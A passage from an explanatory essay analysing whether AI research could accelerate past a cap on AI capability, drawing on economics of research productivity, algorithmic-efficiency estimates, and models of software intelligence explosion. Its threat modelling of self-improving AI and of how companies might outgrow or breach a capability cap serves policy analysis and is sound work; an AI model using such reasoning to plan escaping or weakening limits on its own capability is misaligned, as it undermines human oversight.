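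These explanations work better for companies and whole economies than for chips. Slow adoption by customers and unfair competition cannot easily explain why a given percentage gain in transistor density takes so many more engineers than it used to. They probably would not explain a slowdown in algorithmic efficiency gains either, because algorithmic efficiency is also a technical measure that researchers can test without waiting for the market.

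Some of the disagreement about β comes from this choice between counting ideas and counting growth. In *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, Neves and Sequeira (2018) used a meta-regression, a statistical comparison of many published estimates, and concluded that existing knowledge has a large positive effect on the production of new knowledge. In the equation for absolute gains, existing knowledge enters as A^(1−β), so it helps only if β is below 1. A β of 3.4 for the US economy would make the exponent −2.4, and every addition to knowledge would reduce the number of new ideas a given team finds. Both results could be right if output in these studies often means patents or publications, because a growing stock of knowledge may help researchers write patents while each patent contributes less to growth.

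### Knowledge wears out and talent thins out

Alston and Pardey's main objection is that Bloom and colleagues assume research raises productivity immediately and for ever. Economists who study farm research usually treat knowledge as a stock that research builds up and that gradually wears away. For example, insects evolve to attack a resistant crop, and breeders have to replace it just to keep yields from falling. One standard model spreads the effects of a year's research over 35 years, and another over 50.

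In the farm models, a constant amount of research eventually produces no growth, even if researchers are as capable as ever, because everything they discover goes into replacing what has worn out. Alston and Pardey agree that growth per researcher has fallen, but for this reason they don't accept the fall as evidence that ideas are harder to find. With their own measure of research effort, US productivity growth per unit of research fell by a factor of 38 between 1935 and 2005, almost the same as the figure they dispute.

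An OECD review is closer to Bloom and colleagues' view on farming. It says that broader measures of American agricultural technology also show a slowdown, and that changes in climate or pests do not easily explain it. This kind of loss of past gains is probably less important for AI. Some training methods become useless when the design of models changes, but nothing like an evolving pest makes the others less effective.

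The average ability of researchers may also have fallen. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, point out that the share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people were already researchers, each wave of recruits would lower the average. They estimated the decline using earnings as a guide to ability. Researchers who left for other work earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less productive than the rest. In their model, researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because far more people went to college.

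That loss stops once the share of workers in research stops rising, but fishing-out continues, so a forecast that attributes all of the decline to fishing-out will be too pessimistic. In Ekerdt and Wu's calculation, separating the two raises the predicted long-run growth rate by a factor of 1.85. Dividing Bloom and colleagues' β for the US economy by the same factor would reduce it from 3.4 to about 1.8, which is still well above 1.

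A later appendix by Ekerdt and Wu (2026) adds evidence that does not depend on earnings. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received about 40% fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. Scientists and engineers in a younger generation also scored lower on an aptitude test than their predecessors, while other workers did not. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge other explanations for the patent result. For example, newer inventors may be just as able but have more to learn before they can contribute, which would be a form of fishing-out.

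Bloom and colleagues' wage adjustment should already remove some of this effect, since weaker researchers earn less. The adjustment is incomplete because the graduates whose income they use as a benchmark may also have become less able on average as colleges expanded. They acknowledge this problem, and they found similar results when they repeated the calculations with income per person instead of graduate pay.

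A company that doubles its human research staff has to hire people it previously turned down, but every copy of an AI system is as good as the first. Estimates of β from human research therefore probably make research by AI look somewhat harder than it would be.

### From industry to AI

Fort and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues' equation can match any history as long as β may take a different value for each industry and period. This limits what anyone can infer from one industry about another, though it doesn't prove the equation wrong. β ranges from 0.2 for chips to 7.2 for corn, which is too wide a range to give a usable prediction for AI.

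The philosopher David Thorstad nevertheless draws on this evidence in *Against the singularity hypothesis* to argue against the view that AI systems will improve themselves until, within a short time, they are far more intelligent than people. That would require progress to stay fast over many rounds of improvement. If good ideas become harder to find, each round should bring less than the last unless research effort grows enough to compensate. Thorstad does not claim to prove that effort won't grow enough, but he thinks people who predict such extraordinary growth in intelligence owe strong evidence for it and have not provided it.

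He is right that a feedback loop alone doesn't guarantee acceleration, but one of his examples, Moore's law, is a poor choice. If chip designers had been programs running on the chips they designed, doubling the density would have doubled their number. At the pace of Moore's law, their number would have doubled every two years, but a doubling every ten years was enough to sustain that pace. With β at 0.2 and λ at 1, each doubling of density would have taken 57% as long as the one before. In actual chip-making, the need for factories and experiments, rather than fishing-out, would soon have stopped this acceleration.

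The economy-wide figure supports Thorstad much better. If β were 3.4 and the number of researchers doubled whenever A did, each doubling of A would take more than five times as long as the one before, and progress would soon become very slow.

A cap on AI would be much harder to maintain under the higher of these two values. Suppose AI systems raised research effort a thousandfold and kept it there. With the r of about 0.3 for the US economy, algorithmic efficiency would double about three times before its growth rate fell back to where it started, and a company would need around an eighth as many chips to reach a given capability. With the r of 5 for computer chips, efficiency would double about fifty times, if physics allowed that many. Algorithmic efficiency resembles chip density more than the productivity of a whole economy, because it is a narrow technical measure and doubles quickly.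 But estimating r for AI requires data from AI research, not just this resemblance.

Slowing progress may also be unusual. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a forum post, accepts that steady growth takes exponentially more research but notes that people also get better at finding ideas. It argues that growth has sped up over the long run, so these improvements have generally outpaced the rising difficulty, which would make the last fifty years the exception. At least in models like Jones's, growth sped up because better technology led to larger populations, which found more ideas. The same loop would return if the number of AI researchers grew as AI became more efficient.

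### More minds and better minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, answered this kind of argument in 2013, before Thorstad or Bloom and colleagues wrote. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asks how much one gains by using intelligence to build better intelligence, which he calls the return on cognitive reinvestment. He argues that industrial history offers little evidence about this return because the human brain barely changed while industry grew. Firms hired more people and gave them better equipment, but each generation of engineers had much the same brains as the last. The record therefore shows the returns to more human minds, but not the returns to better minds, which a self-improving AI would depend on.

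He looks to evolution for evidence about better minds. A human brain is only about three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two species separated a few million years ago, recently in evolutionary terms. Yet only humans went on to build cities and rockets. If improvements to a mind quickly brought diminishing returns, evolution should have needed far longer to produce such a difference.

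The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is a single case and hard to interpret. Humans also acquired language, which lets each generation build on what the last one knew, so some of the difference comes from accumulated knowledge rather than better individual brains. Evolution also produced its improvements without research. Better equipment gives at least a hint about the returns to researcher quality. Engineers designing chips in 2014 had vastly more powerful computers than those in 1971, yet it took 18 times as many of them to keep chips improving at the same pace. Faster computers are different from smarter engineers, but anyone who expects researcher quality to overcome rising difficulty has to explain why so much better equipment didn't.

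Ekerdt and Wu's work is about ability, but it cannot settle the question because their model adds researchers together, weighted by productivity. Yudkowsky's and Tadepalli's arguments both depend on this method being wrong when differences in ability are large.

Capping AI at human level would make much of this dispute irrelevant while the cap held, because AI researchers could become more numerous but not smarter. Industrial research also grew by adding researchers, so Bloom and colleagues' findings apply more directly to a capped world than to the unlimited self-improvement Thorstad was writing about.

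Yudkowsky's argument applies to AI systems above the limit. If he is right, the first company to build a system above it might advance much faster than industrial history suggests. Governments would then have less time to respond to a breach, and companies would have more reason to attempt one.

Speed is harder to classify. Yudkowsky lists faster thinking, larger brains and better designs as improvements that can feed back into research. An AI system with the judgement of a good human researcher that works fifty times as fast would do about a year's thinking in a week, even if it never had an idea that a person could not have had. Whoever writes the cap would have to decide whether such a system counts as human-level. If it does, companies could legally build research staffs that work far faster than any Bloom and colleagues studied.

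## How easy gains run out in AI research

AI research advances through particular changes to how people build, train and run models. The gains from these changes run out unevenly, whereas difficulty in the formula rises smoothly as algorithmic efficiency grows. Some changes work only once and others soon reach a ceiling, while new methods and larger computers make new gains possible. Any β that economists measure for AI reflects the net effect, so it may change over time.

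### Fixes that stop working

Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up. One came from removing duplicate passages from web text, which saves the computation spent training on repeated text. The other came from correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Experiments in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla suggested about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, one of the adjustable numbers inside a model. A developer can make each of these corrections only once. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering pretraining data is also a one-time boost. Data for later stages of training may be easier to keep supplying, since AI systems could help design new reinforcement-learning environments.

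Other improvements have a ceiling. A kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, can't use more than 100% of the chip's capacity. If a kernel uses 50% now, researchers can at most double its speed, however many of them work on it.

An improvement can also stop mattering because something else has become the bottleneck. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half of the computation, and AI systems can improve only the second. Doubling the efficiency of the second process cuts the total cost to 75% of what it was. Another doubling cuts it to 62.5%, and a third to about 56%. The total can never fall below half, because the first process costs as much as ever. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency is given by

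1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A 1% improvement in the second process raises A by 1% times that process's share of the total cost. This share starts at 50% and falls to 11% after three doublings.

Cunningham and colleagues use this reasoning to explain what they call growth spurts. Early on, AI improves the second process, which produces better AI that makes the next improvement faster. This acceleration may sustain itself for a while, but it stops once the second process is near its ceiling or accounts for little of the cost, unless AI also learns to improve the first process.

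AI seems most likely to help where results are cheap to check, such as making models run faster or finding better ways to prompt them. New architectures are harder to test because finding out whether one works may require paying for a large training run. Even a short burst of progress would permanently weaken a limit on AI capability, because the efficiency gains would remain after the burst ended.

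### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, might produce a burst of progress followed by a slowdown. They compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples, but they pick slowly. Agents pick faster for the same money, but only up to a certain height. The share of apples still on the tree is

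h × e^(−px − qy) + (1 − h) × e^(−px)

Here h is the share of apples that agents can reach, and x and y are the money given to people and to agents. The rates p and q measure how quickly each finds apples for a given amount of money. The first term counts the low apples that nobody has picked yet, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can pick.

To see what happens, suppose that agents can reach 60% of the apples and search five times as fast as people for the same money. Suppose also that each $1 million of human work picks about 10% of the apples that remain. With these invented numbers, people and agents working separately would make the following progress:

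| Money spent | Apples picked by people alone | Apples picked by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | 24% |
| $2 million | 18% | 38% |
| $4 million | 33% | 52% |
| $9 million | 59% | 59% |
| $20 million | 86% | 60% |

A company would do best to start with agents and switch to people after spending about $3.6 million, when half the apples have been picked and another dollar spent on either would pick the same number. Spending another $3.6 million on agents would yield only another 8% of the apples, because the agents would mostly be searching branches they had already cleared. After the switch, people pick about 10% of the remaining apples for each million dollars, the same proportion as before the agents arrived, so the company keeps what it gained but returns to its earlier pace.

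In the usual models, better AI either makes each researcher more productive or adds to the number of researchers, so progress stays faster. Those models use a single number, A, to describe the state of a technology. Cunningham and Shetty track easy and hard improvements separately, so it matters which improvements people have already found as well as how many.

A new generation of agents with a longer reach starts another burst. Overall progress would probably look smoother than this, since companies release new models often and human discoveries give agents more to work on. In a second version of the model, the apples that one generation picks determine how high the next can reach. Suppose that 10 extra points of height expose 8% of the apples, and that picking each 1% adds 1.5 points to the next generation's height. That generation gains 12 points, and progress speeds up. If the same 10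 points expose only 5% of the apples, the next generation gains 7.5 points, and progress fades unless people find more apples. Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept, and nobody knows how many apples each extra point of height would expose.

There is some evidence that easy gains run out in AI research. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an agent about two days to speed up the training of a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made the model reach GPT-2's level about 11% faster. Karpathy had missed these improvements himself but did not consider them groundbreaking, and many were adjustments to settings. On AlgoTune, a test of how well agents speed up programs, an agent achieved one of the largest gains, a 142-fold speedup, by replacing plain Python code with calls to a fast library.

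A public contest to train a model to GPT-2's level as fast as possible offers a comparison between human and AI contributions. Since May 2024, 77 records have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%, and several large models now use it. Two contributions from AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9%. The AI contributions came late in the contest, when every percentage point was harder to gain, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI systems.

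In July 2026, Cunningham and other researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measured how spending affects speed gains in the contest. They estimated that each 1% gain costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. Agents were cheaper at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The human figure comes from interviews with contestants and the agents' curve from a single run, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

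Cunningham and Shetty estimated that in March 2026 agents could improve a well-studied algorithm as much as a professional could in between a week and a month. That estimate is probably already too low. In November, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was much better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster.

The model also leaves out the chips that experiments need, and it assumes that finding one improvement doesn't help find the next. Tadepalli notes that it treats AI labour as abundant, so it doesn't cover the gains from running more AI researchers on the same chips.

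A cap on capability would limit how difficult an improvement the agents could find. If it kept them below the level of good researchers, they would soon run out of improvements they could find, and further progress would depend mostly on people. A cap at the level of the best human experts would give much less protection, because agents could then find any improvement that people can.

### New methods and saved-up gains

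Progress can also become easier when somebody invents a new method. In 2024, leading developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks began rising about 90% faster in April of that year. METR's measure of the length of task that AI systems can complete also began growing about 40% faster in October. Davidson attributes part of the recent acceleration to AI progress becoming easier rather than to more research effort, and gives reinforcement learning as his example.

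Reasoning training may have sped up each company's progress only once. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separates the trend by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's acceleration, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did, because progress at the industry's leading edge did not speed up a second time.

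Methods like this allow progress even when pretraining doesn't improve. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores for open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result would carry over, especially once a cap left companies with no other way to improve their models.

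A sudden gain may also come from research that a company did earlier but had not used. The early-2026 acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which Cotra and Denain put at about sevenfold, could be such a case. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Larger training runs followed. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but thinks any alternative should have to be better than it. If it is right, the episode gives some idea of what would happen if a cap were lifted after years of research had accumulated while it was in place.

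### Gains that need larger computers

Some algorithms are worth using only on large computers, so each increase in computing power gives researchers new improvements to look for. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden compare two estimates for image recognition. OpenAI measured the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI let the level vary and found a doubling every 9 months. Davidson and Houlden take the difference as a sign that researchers had been collecting easy gains at each new scale, and that these gains would stop if computing power stopped growing.

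*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues) found a much larger effect in language models. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models to measure each one's contribution. Together, these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. From other published work, they estimated that the remaining innovations added less than another tenfold, leaving a gain of more than 200-fold unexplained.

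Further experiments suggest that scale accounts for much of the gap. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a comparison between modern transformers, the type of model behind current chatbots, and an older type called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with a training budget of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continues, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient at 10^23. Most of the efficiency gain comes from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new ideas may therefore have come from a few older ones that became more useful with scale. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure assumes that the trend holds for another five orders of magnitude.

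If most gains depend on scale, freezing training compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the level of algorithmic progress, A. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect unless T also rises. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, adds that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computation to find and test.

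But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that under a long freeze, people or AI systems would look for ways to get more from small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities kept improving in the year before its February 2026 essay, without much growth in training compute. A freeze would probably slow algorithmic progress at first, but this initial slowdown is weak evidence about what would happen after several years.

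### How fast algorithmic efficiency has grown

Published estimates range from about 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The cost of reaching GPT-2's level fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues of 3-fold for pretraining and a 2025 estimate by Whitfill and colleagues of 3.5-fold for all of training. They read Gundlach and colleagues' results as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models. Epoch AI gets 2.23-fold for large models from the same work.

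Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a publicly available training method and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations per model. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, a factor of about 1.9 a year.

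| What the estimate covers | Method | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | Experiments with and without key innovations | 1.5× |
| Pretraining, small models, including data | Retraining with each year's methods and text | 1.9× |
| Pretraining, large models | Extending trends from small experiments | 2.2–2.5× |
| Reaching GPT-2's level, 2019–2026 | Training time for a fixed loss | 2.5× |
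| Pretraining, language models | Statistical fit to past models | 3× |
| All stages of training | Published estimate from 2025 | 3.5× |
| All stages of training | Epoch AI's best guess | 10× (2× to 50×) |

The last figure and its 80% interval are a personal judgement by the essay's author, who says it might change from day to day. Several of the middle estimates agree well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares an Epoch AI estimate, Amodei's guess of about 4-fold a year, and a figure of about 3-fold a year that researchers derived from falling prices. By all three, the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months.

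Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had contributed more than anything else to the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world at the time. Kaplan also said outsiders usually overestimate how much computation went into these models. That would make their estimates of algorithmic progress too low, because they calculate it as the improvement that remains after accounting for additional computation.

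One of the main reasons the estimates disagree is the lack of reliable figures for training compute. Some researchers pick a level of performance and plot how much computation successive models needed to reach it. With only a few models on each plot, this can produce absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold gain in a year. Others fit a statistical model to many systems at once, as Epoch AI does with its capabilities index to separate the effects of better software and more computation. The result then depends on the statistical model's assumptions. The 2024 estimate of 3-fold a year assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could have made the estimated rate up to nine times too high, though it could also have made it too low.

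The estimates also measure different things. Many leave out most of the gains from post-training, which have been especially important since 2024. Experiments on small models miss gains that appear only at large scale. Estimates based on benchmarks may be too high if developers prepare their models for the tests.

Researchers also disagree about whether to count better data. Some of the largest reductions in training compute come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Because distillation requires a stronger model, it helps developers catch up with the best systems more than it helps them surpass those systems. Under a cap, it could make human-level AI cheap long before it helped anyone exceed human level.

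The differences between these estimates matter a lot for a cap. At 1.5-fold a year, 1,000 chips could do what once required 16,000 after almost seven years, compared with about 14 months at 10-fold. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether self-sustaining acceleration will happen, more than knowing everything else in the model would.

### How far AI software is from its limits

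Efficiency can't improve forever, since no algorithm will make a pocket calculator do the work of a human expert. Forethought estimates that when AI first fully automates AI research, training will still be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude less efficient than it could be. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this leaves room for 20 to 53 doublings in efficiency.

Davidson and Houlden begin with the human brain, which performs an estimated 10^24 operations during a lifetime of learning. They assume that the AI system would take 10^28 operations to train, or 10,000 times as many. Since both figures are uncertain, they put the gap at between 2 and 6 orders of magnitude. They then ask how much more efficient than human learning an AI system could become:

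| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain |
|---|---|
| More data for a brain of a given size | 10–100,000× |
| More time on relevant subjects | 3–10× |
| Better teaching material | 3–300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10× |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3–30× |
| Better communication between AI systems | 3–10× |

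The large figure for data comes from the Chinchilla experiments, which found that a language model makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation when it is trained on about 20 pieces of data per parameter. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between its cells. If it takes in one piece of data a second, it receives about 10^9 in thirty years, far fewer than 20 per synapse. If the same rule applied to brains, which it may not, a smaller brain with more data could learn as much with 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation.

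Multiplying all the gains in the table gives between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought the upper figure extremely high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they reduced it to 10. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives the total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

Most of these numbers are guesses, as they acknowledge. The total is far larger than any gain so far, since even a 700-fold improvement is slightly less than 3 orders of magnitude. A brain also starts life with whatever evolution has built into it, and researchers might struggle to find an equivalent. In their model, returns to research decline steadily as software approaches the limit, so progress would begin to slow well before the limit.

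Their range describes how much more capable AI could become with the same training compute. Whether a cap at human level could hold also depends on how little computation a human-level system could need, which they did not estimate. Judging by the brain, 10^24 operations could be enough. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about a month, at a typical working speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second each. Performing 10^28 operations in the same time would take ten million chips. If algorithms ever became as efficient as the brain, inspectors would have to look for groups with a thousand chips instead of ten million.

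## Why more researchers do not bring proportionally faster progress

The chips used to train an AI system can later run many copies of it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimated that the computing power used to train a then-leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, and expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. Once AI systems can do research, a company with a thousand researchers might therefore gain the equivalent of a million, even if each copy's capability were capped at human level.

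If a field had a thousand times as many researchers, its progress would speed up by much less than a thousandfold. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate and interrupt each other's work, which the formula represents with λ. Some steps in research also take a fixed amount of time regardless of the number of researchers, which the formula leaves out.

### How researchers get in each other's way

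Suppose there are 100 equally promising changes to a training method, and each researcher tries one at random without knowing what the others are doing. Ten researchers will try nine or ten different changes. A hundred will try only about 63, because many will pick the same change as someone else. Three hundred will try about 95. With ten researchers, hiring 1% more would bring 0.95% more changes, so λ is 0.95. With a hundred researchers λ is 0.58, and with three hundred it is 0.16. This is another reason to doubt that λ stays constant as a workforce grows very large.

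Rival companies duplicate even more work because they keep their methods secret. Within one company, a manager can give everyone a different task, but then people have to spend time telling each other what they are doing.

In 1975 Fred Brooks, who had managed the writing of a large operating system at IBM, observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later, an effect now called Brooks's law. Recruits need help from people who already know the work, and everyone has more colleagues to keep up with. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1,225 pairs for 50 people and 124,750 for 500. If each pair needed five minutes a week to coordinate, each person would spend about four hours a week talking in a team of 50 and almost 42 hours in a team of 500. With a 40-hour week, the total work done would peak at around 240 people, and adding more would reduce it.

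Real organisations avoid this by dividing into small groups whose leaders talk to each other. That saves a lot of time, but a result may never reach someone in a distant group who could have used it, and who may then spend a month rediscovering it.

The more a field has discovered, the longer newcomers also have to study before they can add anything, which the economist Benjamin Jones called the burden of knowledge. Researchers respond by specialising, and specialists need colleagues who know what they don't. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), list specialisation among the usual explanations for the growth of large teams in every area of science. The extra years of study count as fishing-out, and the extra coordination between specialists lowers λ.

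### How large is λ?

Economists have mostly found low values of λ. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many published estimates and got an average of about 0.2. At that value, doubling research effort speeds up progress by only 15%. They also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that journals may have printed some results more readily than others. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates from 0.10 to 0.85, most of them below 0.5. If patents are a fair measure of progress, the figures Fort and colleagues collected from American firms imply a λ between about 0.3 and 0.5.

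Several of these numbers may be too low. Sequeira and Neves found that estimates tend to be higher when economists measure research by labour. Spending is a poor measure of research because rising demand for scientists raises their pay, so doubling the spending buys less than double the work. A bad measure also makes research seem to matter less than it does. Erdil and colleagues give the example of patent counts, which a change in patent law can alter without any change in the amount of research. A statistician who didn't know about the new law would conclude that progress barely depends on effort. They report that often no available measure of research explains the data significantly better than setting λ to zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect on progress.

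Even good data may give a poor estimate of λ when research effort and technology have grown together. For the US economy from 1948 to 2014, their correlation is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues use a rule of thumb in which a correlation of ρ reduces n observations to the equivalent of n × (1 − ρ²). By this rule, 67 years of data amount to about three observations, which is far too few to separate λ from β. The same data can still give a good estimate of the ratio between λ and β.

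The average of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues used for AI is much higher than any of these estimates. It may be too high because the computing power available for experiments grew along with the number of AI researchers. A calculation that leaves out computing power overstates the researchers' contribution, since some of the progress came from having more chips.

The speed-up from a larger research workforce depends heavily on which value is right:

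| λ | 10 times as many researchers | 1,000 times as many | 1,000,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10× | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
| 0.6 | 4× | 63× | 4,000× |
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 32× | 1,000× |
| 0.3 | 2× | 8× | 63× |
| 0.2 | 1.6× | 4× | 16× |

The right-hand columns extrapolate far beyond the gradual growth on which economists based their estimates.

A lower λ may delay progress without reducing it. Past growth rates give only r, the ratio of λ to β, so assuming a lower λ means assuming a lower β too. Suppose r is 1.25, algorithmic efficiency has been doubling once a year, and research effort rises a thousandfold and stays there. Efficiency will then double about twelve and a half times before growth slows to its old rate, whatever λ is. This takes 1.8 years if λ is 1, 3.5 years if it is 0.5, and a little over five years if it is 0.3. A low λ would therefore make a cap on AI capability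 weaken more slowly, but the cap would eventually weaken by the same amount.

### Large and small teams

A team's size may also affect what kind of progress it makes. Wu and colleagues analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Smaller teams tended to disrupt their fields with new ideas, while larger ones tended to develop existing ideas.

They measured disruption by looking at what later authors cite. If a paper replaces the work it builds on, later authors will cite the paper and ignore its sources. If it only extends that work, they will cite both. The score is

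D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

where nᵢ is the number of later works that cite only the paper, nⱼ the number that cite both the paper and its sources, and nₖ the number that cite only the sources. A paper for which these numbers are 60, 20 and 20 scores 0.4. The highest possible score is 1.

The difference appears even between teams of one and teams of ten, according to John Walsh, who studies science and innovation. He told The Conversation that small teams can take more chances because a failure costs less money and puts fewer careers at risk. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, James Evans, one of the three researchers, suggested that funders support many small and largely disconnected efforts, as a venture capitalist does, because most attempts at a breakthrough fail.

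A weakness in the score could account for some of the difference. Later authors are more likely to cite one of a paper's sources if it has 100 references than if it has ten, so longer reference lists lower the score even when the ideas are just as original. Large teams may write longer lists. Team size also depends on the project. A large medical trial needs a team, and it usually tests an existing idea.

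Even if small teams are more original, a field can add researchers without becoming less original, because it can grow by adding small teams. AI has gained from both new ideas and refinements. The switch to transformers made training far more efficient at large scale, and many of the records in the GPT-2 training contest came from small refinements. A company with a million AI researchers could put some of them in large groups to refine existing methods and let the others work separately.

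### When the researchers are copies of one AI

Copies of an AI system avoid some of the inefficiencies of a human team. A new copy needs no training because it starts with everything the original learned, so the burden of knowledge falls on one training run instead of on each researcher. Davidson and Tom Houlden, in their paper for Forethought, suggest that copies could also share their activations, the numbers a model computes while it works, which might convey more information than words.

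Copies of an AI still have to find out what the others have done. A million copies form about 500 billion pairs, and if each copy wrote one page of results a day and read every other copy's page, the reading would take an enormous amount of the computing power meant for research. Like human researchers, they would need to divide into groups and rely on summaries, which would lose some information.

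A bigger problem is that copies may all have the same ideas. In the example with 100 promising changes, if every copy has the same five favourites and picks one of them half the time, 100 copies will try only about 44 different changes, compared with about 63 for 100 people who choose at random. If each copy has to claim a change on a shared list before starting work, they will try all 100. Copies could probably keep such a list better than people do, since they don't compete for credit or promotion.

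However, a list prevents duplication only among ideas that somebody has thought of. If the model tends to overlook a certain kind of idea, a million copies may overlook it too, whereas a few hundred people with different teachers and careers might include someone who doesn't. Developers could give the copies different instructions or information, or train several models in different ways. It is unclear how much variety this would produce, and this matters in a capped world because nobody could solve the problem by building a more creative system.

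In METR's experiment on the GPT-2 training contest, the agents' gains soon levelled off, which hints at why more researchers do not bring proportionally faster progress. The agents may have kept returning to the same ideas, or they may have understood only simple improvements. A single run isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6 for AI researchers who work in parallel. They reason mostly that some tasks can't be sped up by adding more workers, and they say they know of no good evidence about the value. They also assume that research labour accounts for half of software progress and computing power for experiments the other half. Since only labour increases in their scenario, they multiply 0.6 by 0.5 to get 0.3, with a range from 0.15 to 0.6. At 0.3, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by 23%.

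Faster thinking can speed up research more than extra copies do, because a fast researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work and can use the result of one idea when choosing the next. Suppose the pace of research scales with the number of researchers to the power of 0.3 and with their thinking speed to the power of 0.5. If an AI system replaces each human researcher with 30 copies that each think 30 times as fast, the extra copies multiply the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and the extra speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together they give a speed-up of about 15 from 900 times as much thinking. Running 900 copies at human speed would give a speed-up of only 7.7.

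If a cap on AI capability did not limit speed, companies could use better algorithms or chips to make each researcher faster and avoid much of the waste that comes from adding more researchers.

### Steps that nobody can hurry

Faster thinking doesn't help while a researcher is waiting for an experiment to finish. Suppose a research cycle takes 100 days, with 80 spent on thinking and programming and 20 on a training run that nobody can shorten. If AI systems do the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the cycle takes 28 days, and even at a thousand times as fast it takes just over 20.

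The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described this limit in the 1960s, when he was considering how much a computer could gain from having several processors. If a share f of the work can't go any faster and the rest goes s times as fast, the whole speeds up by

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

When f is a fifth, the speed-up approaches 5 as s grows but never reaches it. When f is a twentieth, the limit is 20.

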